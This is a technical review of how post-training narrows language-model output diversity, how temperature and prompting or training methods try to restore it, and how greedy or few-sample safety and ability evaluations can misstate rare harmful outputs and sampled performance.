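On HumanEval, almost all of the apparent loss of diversity came from the post-trained model writing fewer wrong programs, although the base model solved so few of these problems that its diversity figure for correct programs is unreliable. On the other five tasks, most of the loss remained when only correct answers were compared. The paper's summary says only 38 percent remained on MBPP, which doesn't match the distances it reports.

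The simple theory of equal rewards doesn't explain why correct answers became less varied, because a reward of 1 for every correct answer would have left their proportions unchanged. The narrow examples used in instruction tuning could explain it, as could a preference for familiar text during DPO, but the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

Repeated attempts also help less when a model's answers vary less. On algebra, Think without reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both right about 49 percent of the time, but RL-Zero's correct answers were about twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised RL-Zero's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7.

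### Few tokens left to choose from

The Olmo 3 study used a temperature of 0.6, so it doesn't directly test whether a high temperature would restore the variety. At the recommended settings (a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.7), the base model's average embedding distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32. That difference is small compared with the effect of post-training, but Karouzos and colleagues made the comparison only for the base model.

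In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) explain why decoding settings have less effect after post-training. They sampled 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, then estimated the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token. It was generally two to five times lower in the post-trained models than in their base versions. At the start of an output, post-training could reduce it from 12 to 1.2.

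If only two tokens are possible, a branching factor of 1.2 means one has a probability of about 95.5 percent and the other 4.5 percent. Raising the temperature to 2 changes these to 82 and 18 percent, which still gives only 1.6 effective choices. Truncation has even less effect, since there are hardly any plausible tokens to remove. The loss of diversity also compounds with length, so halving the number of choices at every step reduces the effective number of 100-token texts by a factor of about 10³⁰.

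In most of the tasks, the branching factor also fell as the output got longer, in both base and post-trained models. The model's earlier choices narrow what can sensibly follow, and inserting unexpected text raises the branching factor again. When Yang and colleagues gave base models a short opening in the style of an assistant, their branching factor fell quickly too. They suggest that post-training mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable text that the base model could already write.

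This fits the formula for reward training, in which the trained distribution is a reweighted base distribution. It also suggests why raising the temperature is a poor remedy. A higher temperature adds randomness at every step, including steps where only one token makes sense, while much of the lost variety depends on a few early choices that the model now nearly always makes the same way. But a similar drop in the branching factor doesn't prove that a prompted base model and a post-trained model produce the same texts.

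### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how far temperature falls short of making a model's answers vary as requested. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. In 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B every time. The model used the instruction only to work out which answer should be more common.

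The logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, show the size of the problem. A's logit was 14.75 higher than B's, which made A about 2.5 million times as probable. A 70/30 split needs a difference of log(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85. Temperature divides the difference, so the required temperature is

T = 14.75 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 17

OpenAI's software allowed a maximum temperature of 2, at which A would still be about 1,600 times as probable as B. Even if it allowed 17, the model would rarely answer either A or B, because a token with a logit 20 below A's would rise to 31 percent of A's probability, and the vocabulary has thousands of such tokens. The logit difference was smaller for some targets. For three options with target probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the top two logits were 3.75 apart, but giving those two the right ratio would still require a temperature of about 7.

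The collapse also appeared when the prompt did not specify an unusual distribution. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78 percent of calls. When Jang and colleagues told it not to choose 42, it chose 37 in 52 percent of calls. Five other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each had their own numbers that they chose disproportionately often.

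Comparisons with base models point to post-training as a major cause. Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the distribution of a model's answers and the requested distribution, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Averaged over five tasks, the distance was 0.19 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 for the instruction-tuned version. It rose from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models still failed on the harder targets. In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321, 0.411 and then 0.442. Extra training on code, without instruction tuning, didn't increase the distance in Qwen2.5.

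The base and tuned models in these comparisons received different prompts, because base models don't reliably follow instructions. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the weights. They added varying amounts of the difference between Qwen2.5's tuned and base weights to the base model. The error rose from 0.198 with none of the difference to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125 percent. The average probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95 over the same range.

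GPT-4o could still describe the distributions it couldn't sample from. Eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, including step-by-step instructions for drawing a random number, gave average errors between 0.43 and 0.52. The error fell to 0.03 when the model was asked for a list of 20 answers or for the probabilities themselves.

Describing a distribution is easier than sampling from it because the model's own probabilities don't need to be spread out. A model can describe a 70/30 distribution perfectly by writing "A: 70%, B: 30%" every time. To sample correctly in separate calls, it would have to give the token A a probability of 0.7. A list works for a similar reason, because the model can balance later answers against earlier ones. When Jang and colleagues asked for a one-item list, the collapse returned. For an even choice among five numbers, the error was 0.60 with one item, 0.24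 with two and zero with five.

The same difference appeared with real opinions. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer Pew Research Center survey questions in the role of people with various ages, incomes and political views. They repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, and 57 of the combinations produced the same answer every time. Over 100 questions, the pooled answers had an average error of 0.46 compared with the actual survey results. Asking the model once per question to estimate how the population would answer gave an error of 0.22. On a subset of 13 questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the error of the role-played answers only from 0.479 to 0.463.

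These answers are short, often a single token, while a long story has many more tokens that temperature can change. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues found a similar limit with poems by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, asking for one poem at a time gave a consistently worse balance of quality and diversity than asking for several poems and the probability of each.

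## How can diversity be recovered without losing quality?

Raising the temperature moves a model along its quality-diversity curve, so its outputs become more varied but worse. A better remedy would move the whole curve, making outputs more varied at the same quality. Users can only change the prompt or switch models, but developers can also change the training.

### Asking for several answers

In Verbalized Sampling, the prompting method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, a user asks for several answers and their probabilities instead of a single answer. To get 30 jokes about coffee, for example:

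1. The user asks for five responses with their corresponding probabilities, and adds the original request for a joke about coffee.
2. The model writes five jokes, each followed by a number such as 0.12.
3. The user makes the same request in five more separate calls.

The user can also ask only for answers below a certain probability, to get less common ones.

When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked a model for one joke five times, they got the same pun each time, about a coffee that "got mugged". When they asked for five jokes in a single request, they got five different ones. They explain that the most likely response to a request for one joke is a particular joke, while the most likely list of five contains five different jokes. The model also gives a probability for each joke, but these are only numbers it writes as text, and in the coffee example they add up to 0.62.

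The tests covered models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1. In creative writing, diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests, and human ratings were 25.7 percent higher. The method recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity, and more capable models gained more from it. Factual accuracy and safety did not decline. Quality fell when the list was too long, so the user makes several calls instead of asking for one long list.

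*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later tested the method on stories of about 800 words. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method raised the average embedding distance between stories from 0.299 to 0.407 and a quality score from 36.0 to 40.4 out of 100.

The probabilities may not be necessary, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as simply asking the model for all the answers it could think of. The comparison used diversity coverage, which is the total quality score of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. If 50 answers include 20 distinct ones with an average quality of 5 out of 10, coverage is (20 × 5) ÷ (50 × 10), or 20 percent.

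They collected 50 answers to each prompt from 18 open models, using prompts from real chatbot conversations. These are the averages for a model picked at random:

| Request | Distinct answers | Average quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two answers at a time | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Asking for a list doubled the number of distinct answers but lowered their quality, and later answers in a list were worse than earlier ones. On another set of prompts, listed answers were only about a third as long. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore suggest asking for one answer at a time when the quality of each answer matters most. Whether a list improves the trade-off seems to depend on the task, since Verbalized Sampling raised both quality and diversity scores in the story test.

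Other changes to the prompt, such as the earlier instruction to write like a startling poet, can add fewer ideas than they seem to.

### Random strings and several models

String Seed of Thought is a prompting method that adds variation by putting a random string into the model's reasoning. The model could, for instance, list five options, add up the string's character codes, divide by five and use the remainder to pick an option. As long as the string varies, the model can follow a fixed rule and still give different answers. It doesn't need to spread its probability over the answers themselves, a task that Jang and colleagues found post-trained models do badly.

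*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports poor results for seed strings with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. Seed strings raised the average embedding distance over four open-ended tasks from 0.174 to 0.230, but quality on one of those tasks fell from 4.90 to 0.46, and accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 79.7 to 61.9 percent. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 16 different shades with seed strings and 18 with ordinary sampling. An 8-billion-parameter model may be too small to carry out the procedure reliably, so larger models could do better.

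Another option is to use more than one model. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that no single model gave the best set of answers to every prompt. They trained a router, a program that reads each prompt and predicts which of the 18 models will have the highest coverage. The router reached 26.3 percent coverage, compared with 23.8 percent for the best single model and 33.0 percent for always choosing the best model for each prompt. Splitting the answers between the router's top two models raised coverage only to 26.7 percent.

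Most of this gain came from quality. The router's answer sets had fewer distinct answers than those of the best single model (38.1 against 42.6) but higher average quality (3.6 against 3.0). The best single model, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, wrote many mediocre answers. The router often chose larger models, so it took two to three times as long. On a different set of prompts, its advantage was not statistically significant.

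### Giving rare tokens more weight

In *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues argue that a model has to learn broad coverage in training before temperature can be useful. They measure precision, the share of generated text that is plausible, and recall, the share of the real distribution that the model covers. Raising the temperature can increase recall at first, but eventually lowers it.

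Suppose a model generates two tokens. For the first, two choices are equally good, but the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. For the second, only one choice is acceptable. The model gives it a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 10,000 bad tokens.

| Temperature | Common good text | Rare good text | Bad text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 78% | 13% | 9% |
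| 2 | 7% | 2% | 91% |

A slightly higher temperature evens out the first choice, which makes the rare good text more likely. A temperature of 2 evens it out further, but bad tokens at the second position then ruin nearly every text. In tests on stories and programming problems, Verine and colleagues found that raising the temperature increased recall little or not at all before reducing it.

Their remedy is to change the loss. Ordinary training minimises −log Q(w), where Q(w) is the model's probability for the next token w in the training text. One of the new losses multiplies this by a weight:

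−Q(w)^(1 − α) × log Q(w)

Training treats the weight as a constant at each step. With α = 1.4, a token with probability 0.01 has a weight of 6.3, and one with probability 0.5 has a weight of 1.3, so the model learns more from tokens to which it assigned a low probability. Another loss excludes tokens whose probability is already high enough.

A model that minimised the weighted loss perfectly would learn Q(w) proportional to P(w)^(1/α), where P is the distribution of the training text. This is P at a temperature of α, so lowering the model's temperature to T = 1/α would bring back P and gain nothing. Any benefit must come from real models falling short of this optimum. If the extra weight helps them learn rare but good tokens, users can lower the temperature to remove bad ones.

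The loss that ignores likely tokens raised recall in both models, but its effect on precision varied. When OLMo 1B wrote stories, recall rose from 8.9 to 12.6 percent and precision stayed almost the same. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, recall rose from 4.4 to 26.9 percent but precision fell from 83.3 to 57.1 percent. Training was also less stable than with the ordinary loss.

The programming results need more care, since their measure of recall can rise just because single attempts get worse. Precision here is the chance that one attempt is correct, and recall is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct, minus precision. For OLMo 1B, recall rose from 36.6 to 48.1 points with the same loss, but precision fell from 42.0 to 6.4. The share of problems solved in 100 attempts, which is the sum of the two, fell from 78.6 to 54.5 percent. For the Llama model, this share rose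 from 47.8 to as much as 51.6 percent.

### Rewards for less common answers

Reinforcement learning can favour one of two equally good answers simply because it was more common to begin with. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a simplified model that chooses directly among a few answers. Let an answer's advantage *a* be its reward minus the average reward. When training raises the average reward, the balance between two answers, A and B, changes at the rate

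d log(p_A ÷ p_B) / dt = p_A a_A − p_B a_B

Suppose A and B are both correct and earn a reward of 1. A starts with a probability of 0.3 and B with 0.2, and a wrong answer with no reward has the other 0.5. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.5. But A's term is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and B's is only 0.10, so A pulls ahead. Solving the equations gives the following path:

| Wrong answer | A | B |
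|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 10% | 62% | 28% |
| 1% | 82% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |

B gains probability at first, as the wrong answer loses it, and then loses probability to A. By the paper's equation, two equally good answers drift apart only while a worse answer still has some probability, and the drift slows as that answer disappears, although the paper calls this collapse inevitable. If A and B were the only answers left, both would have an advantage of zero. A KL penalty also opposes the drift.

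The paper's fix, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the probability of the answer. The training program estimates this probability from a group of sampled outputs, using the share that gave the answer. If 12 of 16 outputs give A, 4 give B, and both answers have a reward of 1, each A earns 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 and each B earns 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. Both answers earn 16 in total, so A no longer benefits from being common. Without a KL penalty, training is at equilibrium when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward.

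The paper compared this approach with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that scores each output against others for the same prompt, on three kinds of puzzle with several valid solutions. The share of valid solutions found rose from 16 to 44 percent for causal graphs, from 32 to 90 percent for three-dimensional structures, and from 9.5 to 61 percent for logical rules. These figures count only valid solutions, so the extra variety was useful.

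Proportional rewards can also lower quality. If one excellent answer gets a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones get 0.1 each, the mediocre answers together get 91 percent of the probability. The method also needs a way to tell when two outputs are the same answer, which is easy for a puzzle but difficult for a story. Almost every story is unique, so the shares in a group would give little information.

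### Keeping the variety of pretraining

Springer, Advani and colleagues approach the problem by separating what a response is about from how the model writes it. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), they write the probability of a response y to a prompt x as

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z), with the sum running over all z

where z is a short description of the content, such as its topic, setting and characters. Instruction tuning should change Q, so that the model follows requests well. But it also changes R, and the model learns the narrow range of content in its examples.

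One method for preserving diversity during instruction tuning adds tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" before each passage of the pretraining text, so that the base model learns to predict both tags and text. It also tags the responses used for instruction tuning, but trains the model to predict only the responses, which leaves its predictions of the tags largely unchanged. In use, the model first writes tags and then a response that fits them.

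They trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and measured the entropy of features such as genre and location in their stories. For the largest model, entropy was 8.56 before instruction tuning, 6.88 after ordinary tuning and 8.30 after tuning with the tags. The tags therefore recovered about 85 percent of the lost entropy, compared with 73 percent for the smallest model and 56 percent for the middle one. Average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3 percent with the tags and 62.4 without. Across temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1, the tagged model's stories were much more diverse at the same judged quality.

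Developers can't add this method to an existing model at the instruction-tuning stage. When Springer and colleagues used tags only during instruction tuning, diversity was close to what ordinary tuning produced. Diversity also dropped when the trained model wrote its response without writing the tags first.

### Fine-tuning on many people's answers

If developers have examples from the population they want a model to imitate, ordinary fine-tuning may be enough. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divides the model's figure by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are more varied than people's.

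The experiment used four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 individual answers, all four models came within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could move a model further from the human level. The fourth model started close to that level, but its ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. In a similar test on computer programs, two models started too varied and two too uniform, and all four moved towards the human level.

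The paper proves that the difference between the two matching probabilities is at most √KL(p || q), where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. A model that predicts people's answers well enough must therefore have about the right diversity. But a model can have the right diversity without representing people accurately. If people split 70 to 30 between two answers and the model splits 30 to 70, two random answers from either source match 58 percent of the time.

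### Training a model to vary its answers on request

Some training methods give the model an extra input that selects among different answers. In MoDA, the method from *Forty Shades of Blue*, this input is a numbered role. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, once under each instruction from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". A separate model then scores the answers for quality. If an answer's score passes a threshold set by the original model's answers to the same prompt, it also earns a reward for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five. Users can then include the six roles to get varied answers or leave them out to get one ordinary answer.

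After training, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, up from 18. Across the four open-ended tasks, with reasoning turned off, the average embedding distance rose from 0.164 to 0.419. Adding the roles without training had a much smaller effect. Training for diversity without the quality threshold produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the roles were in use.

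The paper reports that MoDA improves both quality and diversity, but its main comparison measures them on different tasks. It measures diversity on open-ended prompts, and quality as accuracy on general benchmarks, which the model answers without roles. Accuracy rose from 62.9 to 73.2 percent with reasoning off, mostly because of gains on two multiple-choice tests, but only from 75.8 to 76.8 percent with reasoning on.

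Results for the quality of the varied answers were mixed. With reasoning off, quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47 on a benchmark of novel responses but fell slightly on two scientific tasks. With reasoning on, quality on the novel-response benchmark fell from 4.90 to 3.39, while embedding distance rose from 0.258 to 0.800.

PRISM uses random noise instead of numbered roles. Xu, Zhu and colleagues collected many answers to each prompt from several models and selected a few that together covered as many features as possible. During fine-tuning, they added noise to the vectors that represent special tokens in the prompt, such as those marking where it begins. When using the model, they added new noise for each answer so that the answers could differ. The table shows results for stories by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with embedding distance multiplied by 100.

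| Method | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| GEM, a diversity-preserving form of fine-tuning | 42.3 | 44.6 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| PRISM without noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |

PRISM had by far the highest quality and nearly the highest diversity. Removing the noise lowered quality by 9.2 points but diversity by only 1.3, so most of the diversity seems to come from the varied training examples. It is less clear why noise improves quality so much.

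### Evidence on larger models

Few of these studies trace full curves, so the evidence that a method moves the whole curve is often indirect. The table below compares the strength of that evidence and the models used.

| Method | Tested on | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Sampling | Leading commercial models of 2025 | Moved it in creative writing |
| Asking for a full list | Models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mostly moved along it |
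| Seed strings | An 8-billion-parameter model | Moved along it, at a high cost |
| Routing | Open models up to 72 billion parameters | Moved it slightly |
| Weighted losses | Models up to 8 billion parameters | Moved it slightly on some tasks |
| Inverse probability scaling | Puzzles and molecule design | Found more valid answers, but no full curve |
| Tags in pretraining | Models up to 2.5 billion parameters | Moved it clearly for stories |
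| Fine-tuning on people's answers | Models up to 4 billion parameters | Matched human diversity, but no curve |
| MoDA | Models of 8 to 9 billion parameters | Moved it on some tasks, along it on others |
| PRISM | Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Moved it for stories |

Researchers have tested only the prompting methods on large commercial models, which newer models have since replaced. When Liu, Xu and colleagues asked for full lists, GPT-5.4 covered 21.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered 20.8 percent, slightly less than the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. But Claude's answers had an average quality of 5.0, compared with 3.0 for OLMo 2.

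Results from small models may not hold for large ones. Springer and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. As model size increased, stories became more diverse in the base models but less diverse in the tuned ones. Asking for several stories at once made the tuned models' stories more diverse, but still less diverse than the base models'. A training method would therefore have more lost diversity to recover in the largest models than in the small ones in these experiments.

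## What does a test at low temperature miss?

A greedy run gives only one answer to each prompt, but users who sample draw from the whole distribution and can get answers that the greedy run never produces. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a request, a safe one with 99 percent probability and a harmful one with 1 percent. At T = 0.5, the temperature rule squares both probabilities, and the harmful answer's share falls to 0.01² ÷ (0.01² + 0.99²), or about 0.01 percent.

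If the harmful answer has probability p, a test of n samples finds it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95 percent chance of finding it requires n = log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − p) samples, which is roughly 3 ÷ p when p is small.

| Setting | Probability of the harmful answer | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 1% | about 300 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.14% | about 2,100 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.01% | about 29,000 |
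| Greedy | 0 | never appears |
| T = 1 with top-p = 0.9 | 0 | never appears |

Top-p sampling never produces the harmful answer here because the safe one already holds more than 90 percent of the probability. So if it truncates, a test at a temperature of 1 can miss as much as one that uses greedy decoding. If users send the request a million times at that temperature without truncation, they get about 10,000 harmful answers.

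Greedy decoding can also overstate a risk. If the harmful answer had a probability of 60 percent, a greedy test would show it every time.

The calculation treats each answer as a single outcome. It applies to real text when one early token determines whether the model refuses. Otherwise, applying temperature at each token can change the odds by a different amount than calculated.

### Safety tests with repeated samples

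Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. They took one greedy answer to each request and 10,000 samples at temperature 1, and used another model to judge which answers were harmful.

| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
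|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe under greedy decoding, but they differ by ten points after repeated sampling.

With so many samples, even a rare mistake by the judge matters. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, a model that always refused would seem to have answered 63 percent of the requests. The judge seems to do better than this, because even if every Olmo answer it flagged were safe, its error rate on Olmo's answers would be only about 1 in 50,000. Most of the increase for the Llama models is therefore probably real, unless their answers are harder to judge.

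Greedy tests can also mislead researchers about unlearning, which is training a model to forget particular information. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that when methods appeared to work under greedy decoding, the models still leaked most or all of the information under sampling. One of their remedies lowers the entropy of answers about the forgotten material, so that samples stay close to the greedy answer, while maintaining the entropy of other answers.

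A test with fewer samples can show how often a verdict changes between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 1, the label changed between runs for 12.6 to 23.6 percent of prompts, depending on the model. Under greedy decoding, it still changed for 4.9 to 12.0 percent, because of rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent judging.

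The changes were concentrated in borderline cases. Of 112 copyright-related prompts, 89 percent had unstable verdicts, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1, at 3.0 percent of responses, perhaps because some of the text was too incoherent to count as compliance. Testing at a higher temperature therefore doesn't always reveal more harm. Five runs are also too few to find rare behaviour reliably, since they would miss an answer with a probability of 1 percent 95 percent of the time.

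### Forecasting rare behaviour

Large services answer so many requests that developers can't test for every rare failure by sampling. If a model receives a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average, but a test of 1,000 samples would almost certainly find none. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, a test of n samples nearly always gives an estimate of zero, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

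Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. It draws answers from a second distribution in which harmful ones are more common, then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second distribution. An answer that is 100 times as likely under the second distribution therefore counts as one hundredth of an answer. Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights.

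In the same study, another model wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude, even though the meaning stayed about the same. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often users will see harmful answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) dealt with variation between prompts by focusing on the riskiest ones. It measured the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each prompt, then how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. The negative logarithm of this highest probability roughly followed a power law in the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 10,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of prompts rises a hundredfold, so the riskiest prompt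 in a million should have a probability of about 10⁻².

The forecasts came from fitting the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test. Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes tested, 72 percent were. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

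Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed text as a stand-in for all harmful answers, because a model can compute that probability without sampling. Their forecasts also depended on users sending the same kinds of prompts as the testers, and covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the tests did. The forecasts could be too low if attackers change their approach after release.

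Even a service that always decodes greedily can have rare failures, because its users send different prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied this case in small models, for outputs that occur on 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion inputs. Its method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps that each have a probability of one tenth. The method did best in most comparisons when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate, a bias that may be worth accepting in a safety test.

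### Greedy and sampled scores on ability tests

Greedy decoding often gives a higher score than users would get by sampling. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared one greedy run with 16 to 128 sampled runs at a temperature of 1 and no truncation. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, but the size of the differences is still instructive. These are some of the scores:

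| Test | Model | Greedy | Average sampled run | Best minus worst sampled run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 | 11.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Llama-3-8B | 58.5 | 31.8 | 18.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Yi-1.5-9B | 55.5 | 36.4 | 27.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics | Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 11.3 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Redux) | Qwen2-7B | 64.4 | 61.7 | 2.1 |
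| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | Llama-3-8B | 26.8 | 29.2 | 2.8 |

The gap between greedy decoding and sampling was largest on tasks where one bad token can ruin a long answer. Sampling was usually slightly better on AlpacaEval 2, whose open-ended requests are fairly simple, but greedy decoding usually did better on two harder sets of open-ended requests. The decoding method could also change how models ranked: on Arena-Hard, a set of technical problems, Qwen2-7B led Llama-3-8B by 23.7 to 23.5 under greedy decoding but trailed by 16.1 to 18.4 under sampling.

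A single run can make a model look more reliable than it is. In one mathematics problem, a course of ten karate classes costs $60, and a boy's parents won't sign him up again if they end up paying more than $10 per class he attends. He has to attend at least six classes, so he can miss four. Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was correct, but 89 percent of its 128 samples were wrong. The greedy answer also relied on faulty reasoning. The model divided $60 by ten to get $6 per class, subtracted that from the $10 limit, and treated the remaining $4 as four classes.

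Greedy decoding and sampling sometimes give nearly the same score. *EVALOOOP* (2025) measured how many rounds of a programming test each of 13 models could sustain, and found averages of 6.38 with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling.

### Many attempts and the best temperature

Some tasks allow several attempts. If a program can check the answers, one correct attempt is enough, and researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the chance that a random group of k contains at least one of them:

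pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 correct answers in 16 samples, pass@4 is 73 percent.

When there is no checker to pick out correct answers, a common method is majority voting, which samples many responses and takes the most frequent final answer. If the right answer has a probability of 40 percent and three wrong ones have 20 percent each, enough votes will almost always pick the right one. If the right answer has 30 percent and one wrong answer has 40 percent, more votes make the right answer less likely to win. With enough votes, the method therefore tends to find the model's most likely final answer. Greedy decoding may miss that answer because it produces only one text, while the answer's probability can be spread across many texts.

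The best temperature usually rises with the number of attempts. When p is small, pass@k is roughly k times p, so a small increase in p on a hard problem raises pass@k by about k times as much. On an easy problem, one of the first few attempts usually succeeds anyway, so a lower p matters little. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 90 percent chance of a right answer at T = 1, and half are hard, with a 5 percent chance. If each problem has only one plausible wrong answer, the temperature formula gives the values below. The last column also assumes that stray tokens ruin nine out of ten attempts at T = 2.

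| Attempts | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 47.5% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 70.1% | 35.7% |
| 100 | 62.1% | 99.7% | 92.4% |

Of these temperatures, T = 0.5 is best for one attempt and T = 1 is best for ten or a hundred attempts. T = 2 is never best, because a higher temperature also moves probability to invalid answers, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues found. The benefit of a higher temperature may also be small in practice, as it was in the programming tests by Verine and colleagues.

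### Does reward training narrow what many attempts can reach?

Training can make a model more accurate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 10 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and after training it always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. Single-attempt accuracy rises from 10 to 60 percent, but pass@100, the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts, falls from almost 100 to 60 percent.

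Researchers have argued since 2025 about how far this describes training with checkable rewards. One view is that reward training mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce. Karouzos and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that fit this view. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook reward-trained ones when both had many attempts, and Dang and colleagues found that instruction tuning on reasoning tasks similarly raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k. The earlier result in which power sampling made a model more accurate without any training is also consistent with this view.

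However, reward training in its ideal form should improve the model's results for any number of attempts. In the formula from the section on post-training, a reward of 1 for correct answers multiplies their odds by exp(1 ÷ β) on every problem. With β = 0.2, a 0.1 percent chance of a correct answer rises to 13 percent.

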